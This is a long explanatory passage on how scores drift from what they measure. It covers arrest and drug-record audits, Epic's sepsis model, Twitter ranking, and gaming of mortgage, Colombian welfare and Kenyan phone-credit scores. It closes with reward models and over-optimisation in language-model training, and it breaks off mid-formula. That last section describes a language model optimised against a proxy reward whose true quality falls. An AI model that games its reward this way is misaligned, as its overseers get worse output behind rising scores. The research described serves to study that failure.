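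Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders. But 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with White offenders. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of cases, while police in and around Nashville did so in 54%. Within each of the two areas, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Detroit has a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

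Fogliato and colleagues still found some racial difference in arrests after adjusting for location and for details such as weapons and injuries, but its size and even its direction depended on which incidents they included. For simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, for example, White offenders seemed less likely to be arrested than Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that no single number describes the effect of race on arrest.

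Arrest rates are low in places with many Black offenders, where most victims are Black too. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't show which explanation is right. Agencies may also record crimes differently, and one that leaves out incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime.

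The second measure here, reported crime, is closer to offending than arrest is, but it still leaves out crimes that nobody reports. Suppose victims report 50% of simple assaults by Black offenders and 38% of those by White offenders. With the arrest rates in the table, 21.5% of all simple assaults by Black offenders and 21.7% of those by White offenders would lead to an arrest, so the gap would almost disappear. These reporting rates are invented, but a higher rate for assaults by Black offenders is plausible, since most violence is between people of the same race and Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people generally report incidents with Black victims more often. This difference in reporting would also explain why the racial mix of arrests roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys.

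Even if the racial gaps cancel out overall, the label can be badly wrong for individuals. Suppose two men each have a 20% chance of committing another violent crime that somebody reports, a rape for one and an aggravated assault for the other. At the average arrest rates across the 16 states, 29% and 63%, their chances of rearrest are about 6% and 13%. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the first man's risk at about half the second's. It would also underrate people who resemble offenders in Memphis, because the police there make fewer arrests.

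A model's inputs have the same problem, because a list of past arrests is an incomplete list of past crimes. If a man lives where police arrest few people, he will probably have a short record and a low chance of rearrest. The model will rate him low risk, even if he commits as many crimes as someone with a long record.

### Drug records in Oakland

For drug crime, the gap is in the opposite direction and much larger. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records from Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived. They started with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographic make-up, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs.

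Drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not White. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city and similar for all races.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published in a journal by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police departments. Each day the algorithm flags the squares with the highest predicted crime as places to patrol. For drug crime in 2011, it would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for White residents, and to people of other races at one and a half times the rate for White residents.

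In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm's estimates placed a steadily larger share of crime in the squares it had already flagged. This shows how a feedback loop could work, but the 20% increase was assumed, not measured, and police in Oakland did not use these predictions to patrol.

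The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, points out that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it doesn't forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair defence of the product, but in making it PredPol concedes the study's point about drug records. Lum, who worked at the human rights data group HRDAG, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because a health survey was available for comparison. No such survey of Oakland existed for car theft or burglary, so we can't use the drug result to estimate the size of the gap for the crimes PredPol did forecast.

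PredPol's founders later did their own study in Los Angeles. According to The Markup, they found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. That is relevant to a police chief deciding whether to buy the software, but it can't show whether either of them sent officers to where the crime was, because analysts often work from the same police records.

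The survey-based estimate is a rough measure of drug crime. It applies national rates to local people, so it would miss a neighbourhood where residents use more drugs than expected for their age, sex and race. It places drug users at home, although some buy and use drugs elsewhere. It also covers only use, while police records include dealing. HRDAG responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. People also lie in surveys, but as Lum and Isaac say, they have more reason to hide drug use from the police.

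These weaknesses could easily explain a twofold or threefold gap, but could hardly explain a 200-fold one. The study is strong evidence that police records misrepresent where people use drugs, but weaker evidence about street dealing, which may well be concentrated in a few places and may be something residents want the police to address.

Together, the two audits rule out a simple correction. A developer who assumed that police arrest too many Black people relative to their offending, and adjusted every arrest label to match, might improve the labels for drug possession but would probably make those for robbery worse.

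### A sepsis score and the doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, a company that makes electronic health records, therefore built a model that gives each hospital patient a risk score between 0 and 100 and updates it about every 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it because they wanted a warning about patients whose sepsis no doctor had noticed yet.

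Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, from three sites. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021, they found an AUC of 0.63. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in that study, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Later tests mostly produced similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

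Such tests count a score as a success if it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often start treatment before that point. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at noon, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 12.20 the patient's score jumps. At 12.45 a laboratory result completes the criteria. The test credits the model with a 25-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose.

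A model can learn to rely on doctors' judgement without anyone intending it. The sepsis model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and in past records patients who got antibiotics had sepsis more often than patients who didn't. An order therefore predicts sepsis well because it reflects the doctor's judgement, which statisticians call label leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such clues. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the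 formal criteria. They repeated the evaluation with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

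In the last row, about 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, the same share as flagging patients at random would find. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said she suspected that some of the model's data encoded doctors' own suspicions. A spokesperson for Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had published on the model's benefits for patients in clinical use. The model could help patients even if it rarely flags sepsis before a doctor suspects it, since an alert may prompt a busy team to act sooner on a suspicion it already has.

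Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with fewer test results. The method also tends to lower the AUC, because it uses each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, whereas patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances of a high score.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and tests of it help separate these explanations. The new model uses a different statistical method (a large set of decision trees), and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 using scores from before patients met the criteria,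 and 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before a doctor's first order. At Michigan, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

The second version was tested under similar disadvantages, with less data and fewer chances for patients with sepsis to receive a high score, but its performance hardly dropped. Flaws in the first version itself therefore probably caused most of its sharp drop in performance. The comparison isn't exact, since the two studies used different years, different definitions of sepsis and partly different kinds of patients.

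Hospitals have only partly switched. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The newer model also has serious weaknesses. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The test at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one.

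### Who counts as having sepsis

In the evaluation of the second version, the definition of sepsis depends on what doctors do, and changing the cut-off cannot fix this. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if there were signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and the record shows a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If every doctor misses a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it. An alert from the model would then count as a false alarm, even though a warning would have been most useful for this patient.

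An alert can also help create the outcome it predicts. A nurse who sees one may ask for a culture and antibiotics, and the patient then meets half of the sepsis definition. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the hospitals introduced the new version, and found no significant change. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, which may have affected the earlier rates in the same way. Conversely, prompt treatment may prevent the organ damage, which is a case of decision dependence.

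The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that gives two hours' warning of the official onset would be five hours late by their standard. However, the clinicians knew they were in a study and may have suspected sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

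Having doctors read the full records of a sample of patients would be a better measure than these automatic criteria. It is slow and can't find an illness that left no trace in the notes, but it could find patients whom the treating doctors missed.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies rank posts by engagement, meaning actions such as liking, replying or lingering. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. Engagement is a sensible proxy if people engage with what they want to see, which researchers can check by asking them.

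In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's algorithm with 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because the recent tweets came from accounts the user had chosen, a taste for following angry people could not by itself explain a difference between the two lists.

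Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a recent one about 52 times in 100. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it evidently increased engagement, but users were hardly more satisfied with what it showed them.

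Users preferred recent political tweets to the ones the algorithm chose by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and after reading them users felt worse about people on the other political side. Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets made readers angrier but also a little happier. It is unclear whether these feelings last. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

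Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about 20. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and contained fewer attacks on political opponents overall. However, this was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list.

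This supports the objection that stated preference is also a proxy. Survey answers may reflect who people would like to be. Someone may say they don't want celebrity gossip, then miss it when it is gone. People may also sincerely want things that are bad for them or for others, such as a timeline in which only their opponents are criticised. If the target is a well-informed public, a ranking based on stated preference could do worse than one based on clicks.

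The survey does show that engagement and stated preference conflicted for political tweets, so they can't both be good measures of what is good for the user. Choosing between them requires a view of what the site is for, or another measure, such as whether people are glad a month later that they used it. The users' ratings can't be that measure for the alternative list, because the list was built from those ratings and would score well on them whatever its effects.

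The results for the alternative list warrant caution because the analysis was exploratory. It covered about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been too few polite tweets from the other political side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by leaving out the more hostile ones, hostility fell a great deal and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and some may have grown tired of answering the same questions about 20 tweets.

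### What audits cannot show

Sometimes no second measure exists, as with the British benefit-fraud model, whose label was any inaccuracy in a claim. Fraud requires intent, as Coston notes, and the records don't show intent. To estimate how many of the inaccurate claims were dishonest, somebody would have to investigate a random sample, interview the claimants and judge whether they were telling the truth.

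A second measure may have the same flaws as the one being tested, a warning Coston and colleagues take from research on measurement. If an auditor compared arrests with reported crimes in a town where nobody trusts the police, both would be low, and their agreement would be little evidence of how much crime there was. Agreement between two measures is reassuring only to the extent that their errors would have different causes. A clear disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the measures must be wrong.

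Auditors also find failures only where there are data to examine. Lum and Isaac studied Oakland drug crime because volunteers had put the city's police records online and a health survey covered drug use. Kamran and colleagues worked at a university hospital that kept every score. Milli and colleagues could use the recent tweets as a baseline because Twitter let its users switch the algorithm off. Failures are much harder to find at a company that publishes nothing and keeps no independent records. Researchers and journalists may also be more interested in a score that fails than in one that works. For both reasons, nobody can work out from published audits what share of scoring systems measure the wrong thing.

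Audits of the same product can reach different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for Epic's first sepsis model. Some of this range comes from differences in method, and some from differences between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so it was less reliable at the hospitals that most needed a good warning.

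An audit of a score does not show how using the score affects people. The study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model did not measure whether fewer patients died. To find out, hospitals would have to compare patients treated with and without the alerts, ideally by introducing the alerts at random.

Most of these audits also examined a system at one moment, after people had time to adapt to it. Writers on Twitter may have learned that angry tweets reach more people. If so, some of the anger in the list of recent tweets was a response to the algorithm, and the comparison with that list understates the algorithm's influence.

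## What happened when people learned how they were scored

Researchers need records from before people reacted to a score, or a similar group with no reason to react, to separate those reactions from the score's original errors. Economists have found such records for American mortgages and Colombian welfare benefits, and they set up their own comparison in Kenya.

Computer scientists study the problem under two names. Strategic classification treats scoring as a game in which a designer announces a rule and each person then changes whatever the rule counts, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites early work from 2016 by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who showed that finding even a nearly optimal rule is in general computationally intractable, though fast methods exist for some kinds of cost. Performative prediction,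 which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, more broadly covers predictions that change the data they are about. One question in this field is whether repeatedly retraining a model on the changed data will ever produce a rule that no longer needs retraining.

People who respond to a score may be gaming it, which changes the proxy but not the target, or improving, which changes both. If a lender's score rewards low debts, a borrower who pays off a credit card gets a better score and also becomes a safer borrower. If the score rewards frequent phone calls, because people with steady incomes make more of them, a borrower who makes extra calls gets a better score but is no more able to repay. The same rule can prompt both responses, as when one pupil studies for an exam and another memorises last year's answers. To tell whether a jump in the proxy after a rule becomes known is a sign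 of damage, one must also know what happened to the target.

### Mortgage lenders and the questions they stopped asking

A mortgage lender that keeps its loans loses money when borrowers default, so it has reason to ask about things that no form covers, such as whether the applicant's overtime is about to end or whether she expects a large bill. Economists call the answers soft information. Hard information is recorded as numbers, such as the credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In the decade before the financial crisis, American lenders increasingly securitised their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), selling them to investors who held them in bundles. The investors never met the borrowers, and judged the loans with statistical models that used hard information.

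Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation spread, lenders came to base interest rates only on the variables they reported to investors, and ignored other evidence of whether a borrower would repay. Among borrowers who looked alike on the reported variables, those who got loans became worse risks over time. The interest rate, which had once reflected the lender's own judgement of the borrower, became a worse predictor of default.

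Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model of loan defaults to data from a period when securitisation was low, then applied it to loans from a period when securitisation was high. The model predicted too few defaults, and it systematically underestimated the risk of borrowers for whom soft information was most valuable.

Selective labels can cause such errors when lenders change whom they approve, even if nobody falsifies a figure. Suppose 100 applicants have a credit score of 640. Eighty of them have secure incomes and a 5% chance of default. The other 20 are about to lose part of their pay and have a 30% chance. A lender that keeps its loans asks about this and turns the 20 away, so its records show a default rate of 5% at a score of 640. A lender that sells its loans doesn't ask and lends to all 100, of whom 10 default. A model trained on the first lender's records will predict only 5 defaults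 among the second lender's borrowers.

The credit score in this example still summarises a person's past borrowing as accurately as before. It was the lender, not the borrowers, who began to act differently, so a designer who watched only for cheating borrowers would have missed the problem.

In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Uday Rajan calls the neglect of lenders' changed incentives "a fundamental cause" of the models' failure. It was surely not the only cause, because house prices stopped rising around the end of the period and borrowers in trouble could no longer sell at a profit or borrow against their homes. That would have made an old model too optimistic even if lenders had questioned everyone as before. Falling prices may also have most harmed the borrowers for whom soft information mattered. But falling prices can't easily explain why interest rates had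 come to depend only on the reported variables while prices were still rising.

### The jump in defaults at a score of 620

Comparing borrowers with nearly identical scores at the same time avoids most of the trouble with house prices. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used a lending-market rule of thumb that made a loan easier to sell if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is practically the same as one with 619, and if anything slightly safer. Yet among securitised loans, borrowers just above the line defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it. If 8 in 100 borrowers defaulted below the line, between 9 and 10 did so above it.

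Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. The effect appeared only for loans where a lender's checks could matter and where soft information determined whether the borrower was a good risk.

In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) accept that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but explain the jump differently. The 620 cutoff goes back to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy the most American mortgages. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the companies released research in the 1990s showing that borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for about half of all defaults. In their guidelines, they then told lenders to use credit score cutoffs to decide how closely to examine an application.

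This makes sense for a lender whether it keeps the loan or sells it. An investigation costs about the same for every applicant, so it pays only for the riskier ones. If lenders investigated people with 619 but not people with 621, defaults would jump at 620 even if lenders sold no loans. Bubb and Kaufman found that, in their main sample of loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, both the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. In their view, the cutoff is not evidence that securitisation made lenders careless.

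Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule of thumb applied only to low-documentation loans, for which borrowers give little proof of income. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) then compared prime and subprime loans, including loans that banks kept. It reports that securitisation affected screening in the subprime market for low-documentation loans, and that both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them contributed. The time to sale matters because a lender that sells a loan within weeks has little to lose if the borrower defaults months later.

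Borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more than those just below it, because lenders looked less closely at applicants above the line. Both explanations involve this weaker screening, whichever is right about securitisation. The claim is narrower than the title of the 2010 paper suggests, which makes it more believable.

### Colombia's poverty index

Colombia used a poverty index to decide which households could receive social benefits, including health insurance. Interviewers visited a household, a formula turned its answers into a score, and households on the poor side of a threshold qualified. Local officials ran the interviews, and some of them were up for election.

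Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, followed the scores over time. At first, politicians seem to have influenced only the timing of interviews, since the number of interviews rose around local elections. Later, at about the time local officials received the scoring formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold, with more households just below it, on the side that qualified. Without manipulation, a village would have no more families just below the threshold than just above it, and Camacho and Conover conclude that some households had their scores lowered.

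This method detects gaming without measuring anyone's poverty, which is useful because the government built the index for lack of a better measure. A bad harvest could make thousands of families poorer, but it would shift the whole distribution of scores without creating a sharp drop at the threshold. The method would miss an official who moved a family from far above the threshold to far below it, because that change would not add to the drop.

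The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and smaller where a municipality had more community organisations, which could presumably make cheating riskier. Interviewers probably changed some scores to correct errors in the index, for example by taking a point off the score of a man who had just lost his job. But there is no obvious reason why they would do this more often where the mayor's race was close.

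In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight cite Camacho and Conover's estimate that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also quote the study's anecdotes about families who moved or hid their belongings, or borrowed and lent children.

Households can game such an index without help from an official. In Indonesia, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues ran a nationwide experiment in which the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. According to Björkegren and colleagues, this caused people to report 16% fewer televisions in a later survey to look less wealthy.

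### Putting a price on gaming in Kenya

In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a phone app. These apps record how people use their phones, and a model turns the records into a credit score. Borrowers have noticed that they are scored this way. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how one lender approved loans, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

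To study such gaming under controlled conditions, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants based on the app's estimates of characteristics such as income. The maximum payment was usually 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week.

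Most of the experiment measured how hard each feature is to fake. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered money for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The behaviour and the amount were random, so differences in how people responded to different offers show the effect of the money.

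The researchers assumed that the cost of faking a behaviour rises with the square of the change. For someone who normally makes *x*₀ calls, making *x* calls instead costs ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², so a payment of *b* per call makes it worthwhile to add *b*/*c* calls. If an offer of 2 cents per call produces four more calls a week, *c* is 0.5. The data fitted this assumption fairly well, except that people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

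The number of texts a person sent was very easy to manipulate, with a *c* of about 0.035. A payment of one cent per text would lead a person to send about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls *c* was 0.48, so one cent per call would lead to about two extra calls a week. Incoming texts and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and averages and measures of variation were harder still. Making one of ten evening calls a minute longer raises their average length by only six seconds.

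Gaming harms accuracy mainly because some people are better at it than others. If every participant sent 29 more texts, the designer could subtract 29 from each total and learn as much as before. But participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A high total may therefore reflect either the right income or a talent for faking, and the designer can't tell which from the score.

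### A rule that allows for gaming

The remedy is to choose the weights of a score by how well it will work after people have responded to it. Suppose a lender wants to estimate a quantity *t*, and a proxy equals *t* exactly as long as nobody games it. If the lender gives the proxy a weight of *w*, each person inflates it by *gw*, where *g* is that person's gaming ability. Let *t* and *g* be independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Once the lender has subtracted the average inflation, the mean squared error is

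(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving the proxy too little weight. The second comes from differences in gaming. It grows quickly because a heavier weight both gives people more reason to game and makes the result count for more.

| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the model to data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrains on gamed data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
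| Minimises the error after people respond | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The ordinary method fits the old data perfectly, but once people respond, its error is 1, the same as for a lender who ignores the proxy. Retraining helps a lot, though the weight swings from 1 to 0.5 to 0.8 before it settles. The final weight is still too high because each round treats people's behaviour as fixed, when a lower weight would make them game the proxy less.

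Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, study this difference between the weight that retraining settles on and the best one. Using the best weight requires commitment, because a lender that used 0.59 would find that 0.74 fitted the resulting data better, and if it switched, people would game more. A government or a search engine may be able to resist switching, but lenders who compete for the same borrowers may not, since each wants the most accurate prediction it can get today.

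With several features, retraining may never settle. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. Retraining brought the error down to 1,491, then up to 4,215, and it was still swinging after a thousand rounds. A rule designed to account for gaming had an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 in use. They chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how large it would be for real lenders.

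Designers often drop every feature that people can easily fake. This throws away useful information, because an easily faked feature may still deserve a small weight. Gaming can occasionally even help. If a company wants to find people who are good with technology, and those people are better at gaming the score, then gaming it is evidence of the skill the company is looking for.

For the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues simulated how each person in their data would respond to different sets of weights, using estimates of how hard each behavior was to change. They picked the weights that gave the smallest error after the simulated responses. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a common form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. Both kinds of rule used at most three features so that participants could read them on a small screen.

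The ordinary rule for guessing income added 0.63 shillings for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 for each outgoing text and added 0.07 for each incoming text. The adjusted, robust rule added 0.54 for each outgoing call and subtracted only 0.11 for each outgoing text. It dropped the term for incoming texts and subtracted 0.12 for each evening text sent or received, a number that is a little harder to fake.

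### Results with the formula hidden and disclosed

In the last weeks of the experiment, participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The experiment randomly varied whether the ordinary or the robust rule applied and whether participants saw the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

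Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when people didn't know the formula. This rose to 75.4% when the formula was on the screen, though few of the individual changes were large enough to rule out chance.

The table gives each rule's typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess. The error is the difference between what a rule paid someone and what it should have paid, given the person's actual characteristic.

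| Conditions | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for changing it | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The ordinary rule was slightly better on normal behaviour, which is where developers usually test their models. When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). When the formula was hidden, the difference was 2% and could be chance (p = 0.089). Compared with the hidden ordinary rule, error was 23% higher when the ordinary rule was disclosed and 9.3% higher when the robust rule was disclosed. A designer who must publish the formula, or expects it to leak, would avoid more than half of the increase in error by using the robust rule.

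For income alone, the robust rule's advantage with disclosure was 5%, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.495). Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income between participants, so even when people behaved normally, the payments were barely more accurate than paying everybody the same. A real lender with years of repayment records could lose more to gaming and would benefit more from a good defence.

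The average over all characteristics also probably overstates the benefit of the robust rule. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) disclose that they chose which characteristics to guess partly by whether the two rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their preregistered plan. They acknowledge that this favours characteristics whose rules are sensitive to gaming. The experiment shows that the method can work when gaming is a serious problem, but the 11% does not indicate how much a typical score would gain.

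The model of behaviour ranked the two disclosed rules correctly but overestimated the error of the worse one. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64, apparently because people gamed the rule less than predicted. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13. A designer could therefore use such a model to choose between two rules, but should be wary of its forecast of the worse rule's error.

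An agency may not be able to spend months paying people to fake their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the offers. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Rules built on the guesses did considerably better than the ordinary rule for income in a simulation, but performed practically the same for intelligence.

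### What each design can establish

The mortgage records cover ten years of real loans, made by lenders with a great deal of money at stake. But much else changed in those ten years, and comparing early loans with late ones can't separate the effects of those changes. Comparing borrowers who scored 619 with those who scored 621 removes whatever affects both groups alike, but interpreting the result requires knowing what else changes at 620, and Keys and colleagues disagree with Bubb and Kaufman about that. The Colombian evidence is more convincing because the cliff appeared at the threshold and at about the time officials got the formula, so any other explanation would have to account for both the location and the timing.

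In Kenya, participants were randomly assigned to see the formula or not, so neither the economy nor the participants' character can explain the overall difference between the two groups. But the stakes were small, each challenge lasted less than a week, and no loan officer or mayor could change the numbers on someone's behalf. Such intermediaries seem to have caused much of the damage in America and Colombia. The experiment may therefore understate what happens when a formula stays in use for years and people can make a living from gaming it.

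The designs also differ in what they reveal about the target. In the mortgage data, the target was repayment, which appeared later in the records, so Rajan and colleagues could see that borrowers with the same reported characteristics had become riskier. In Colombia, the cliff shows that scores moved, but the scores alone can't show how poor the favoured families were. In Kenya, the researchers recorded each person's characteristics near the start and counted every later response as a distortion. That was reasonable for texts and phone calls, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, but this design could not detect whether a score had led people to improve.

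Field evidence on rules designed to resist gaming is still limited. In October 2025 Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work that had built such a rule and tested it on people who were trying to game it, and their data come from 2019 and early 2020. Governments could collect more evidence cheaply. If Colombia had first given its formula to a random half of its municipalities, comparing scores between the two halves would have shown how much disclosure changed them. Outside surveyors could then have visited a few hundred families in each half to find out whether poorer households were losing their benefits to better-connected ones.

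## Reward models and benchmarks as scores for AI systems

Developers of language models pursue high scores much harder than borrowers pursue good credit scores, because part of training consists of repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. One such score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The target is a good answer. Another score is the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, which developers use to compare models and announce progress. Here the target is an ability, such as programming.

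### Training against predicted approval

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and train the reward model on those choices. They can then use its predictions in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to be more likely to write answers with high predicted reward. If developers optimise too strongly for predicted reward, the answers may get worse while the predicted reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

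To measure this directly, a laboratory would need people to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by putting a model in the people's place:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored both answers, and the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
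3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
4. The researchers optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had gone. They used the KL divergence, which is the average, over the answers the model now gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For instance, if a model comes to give only one answer, which it used to give one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9. For best-of-*n* sampling it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted

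*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

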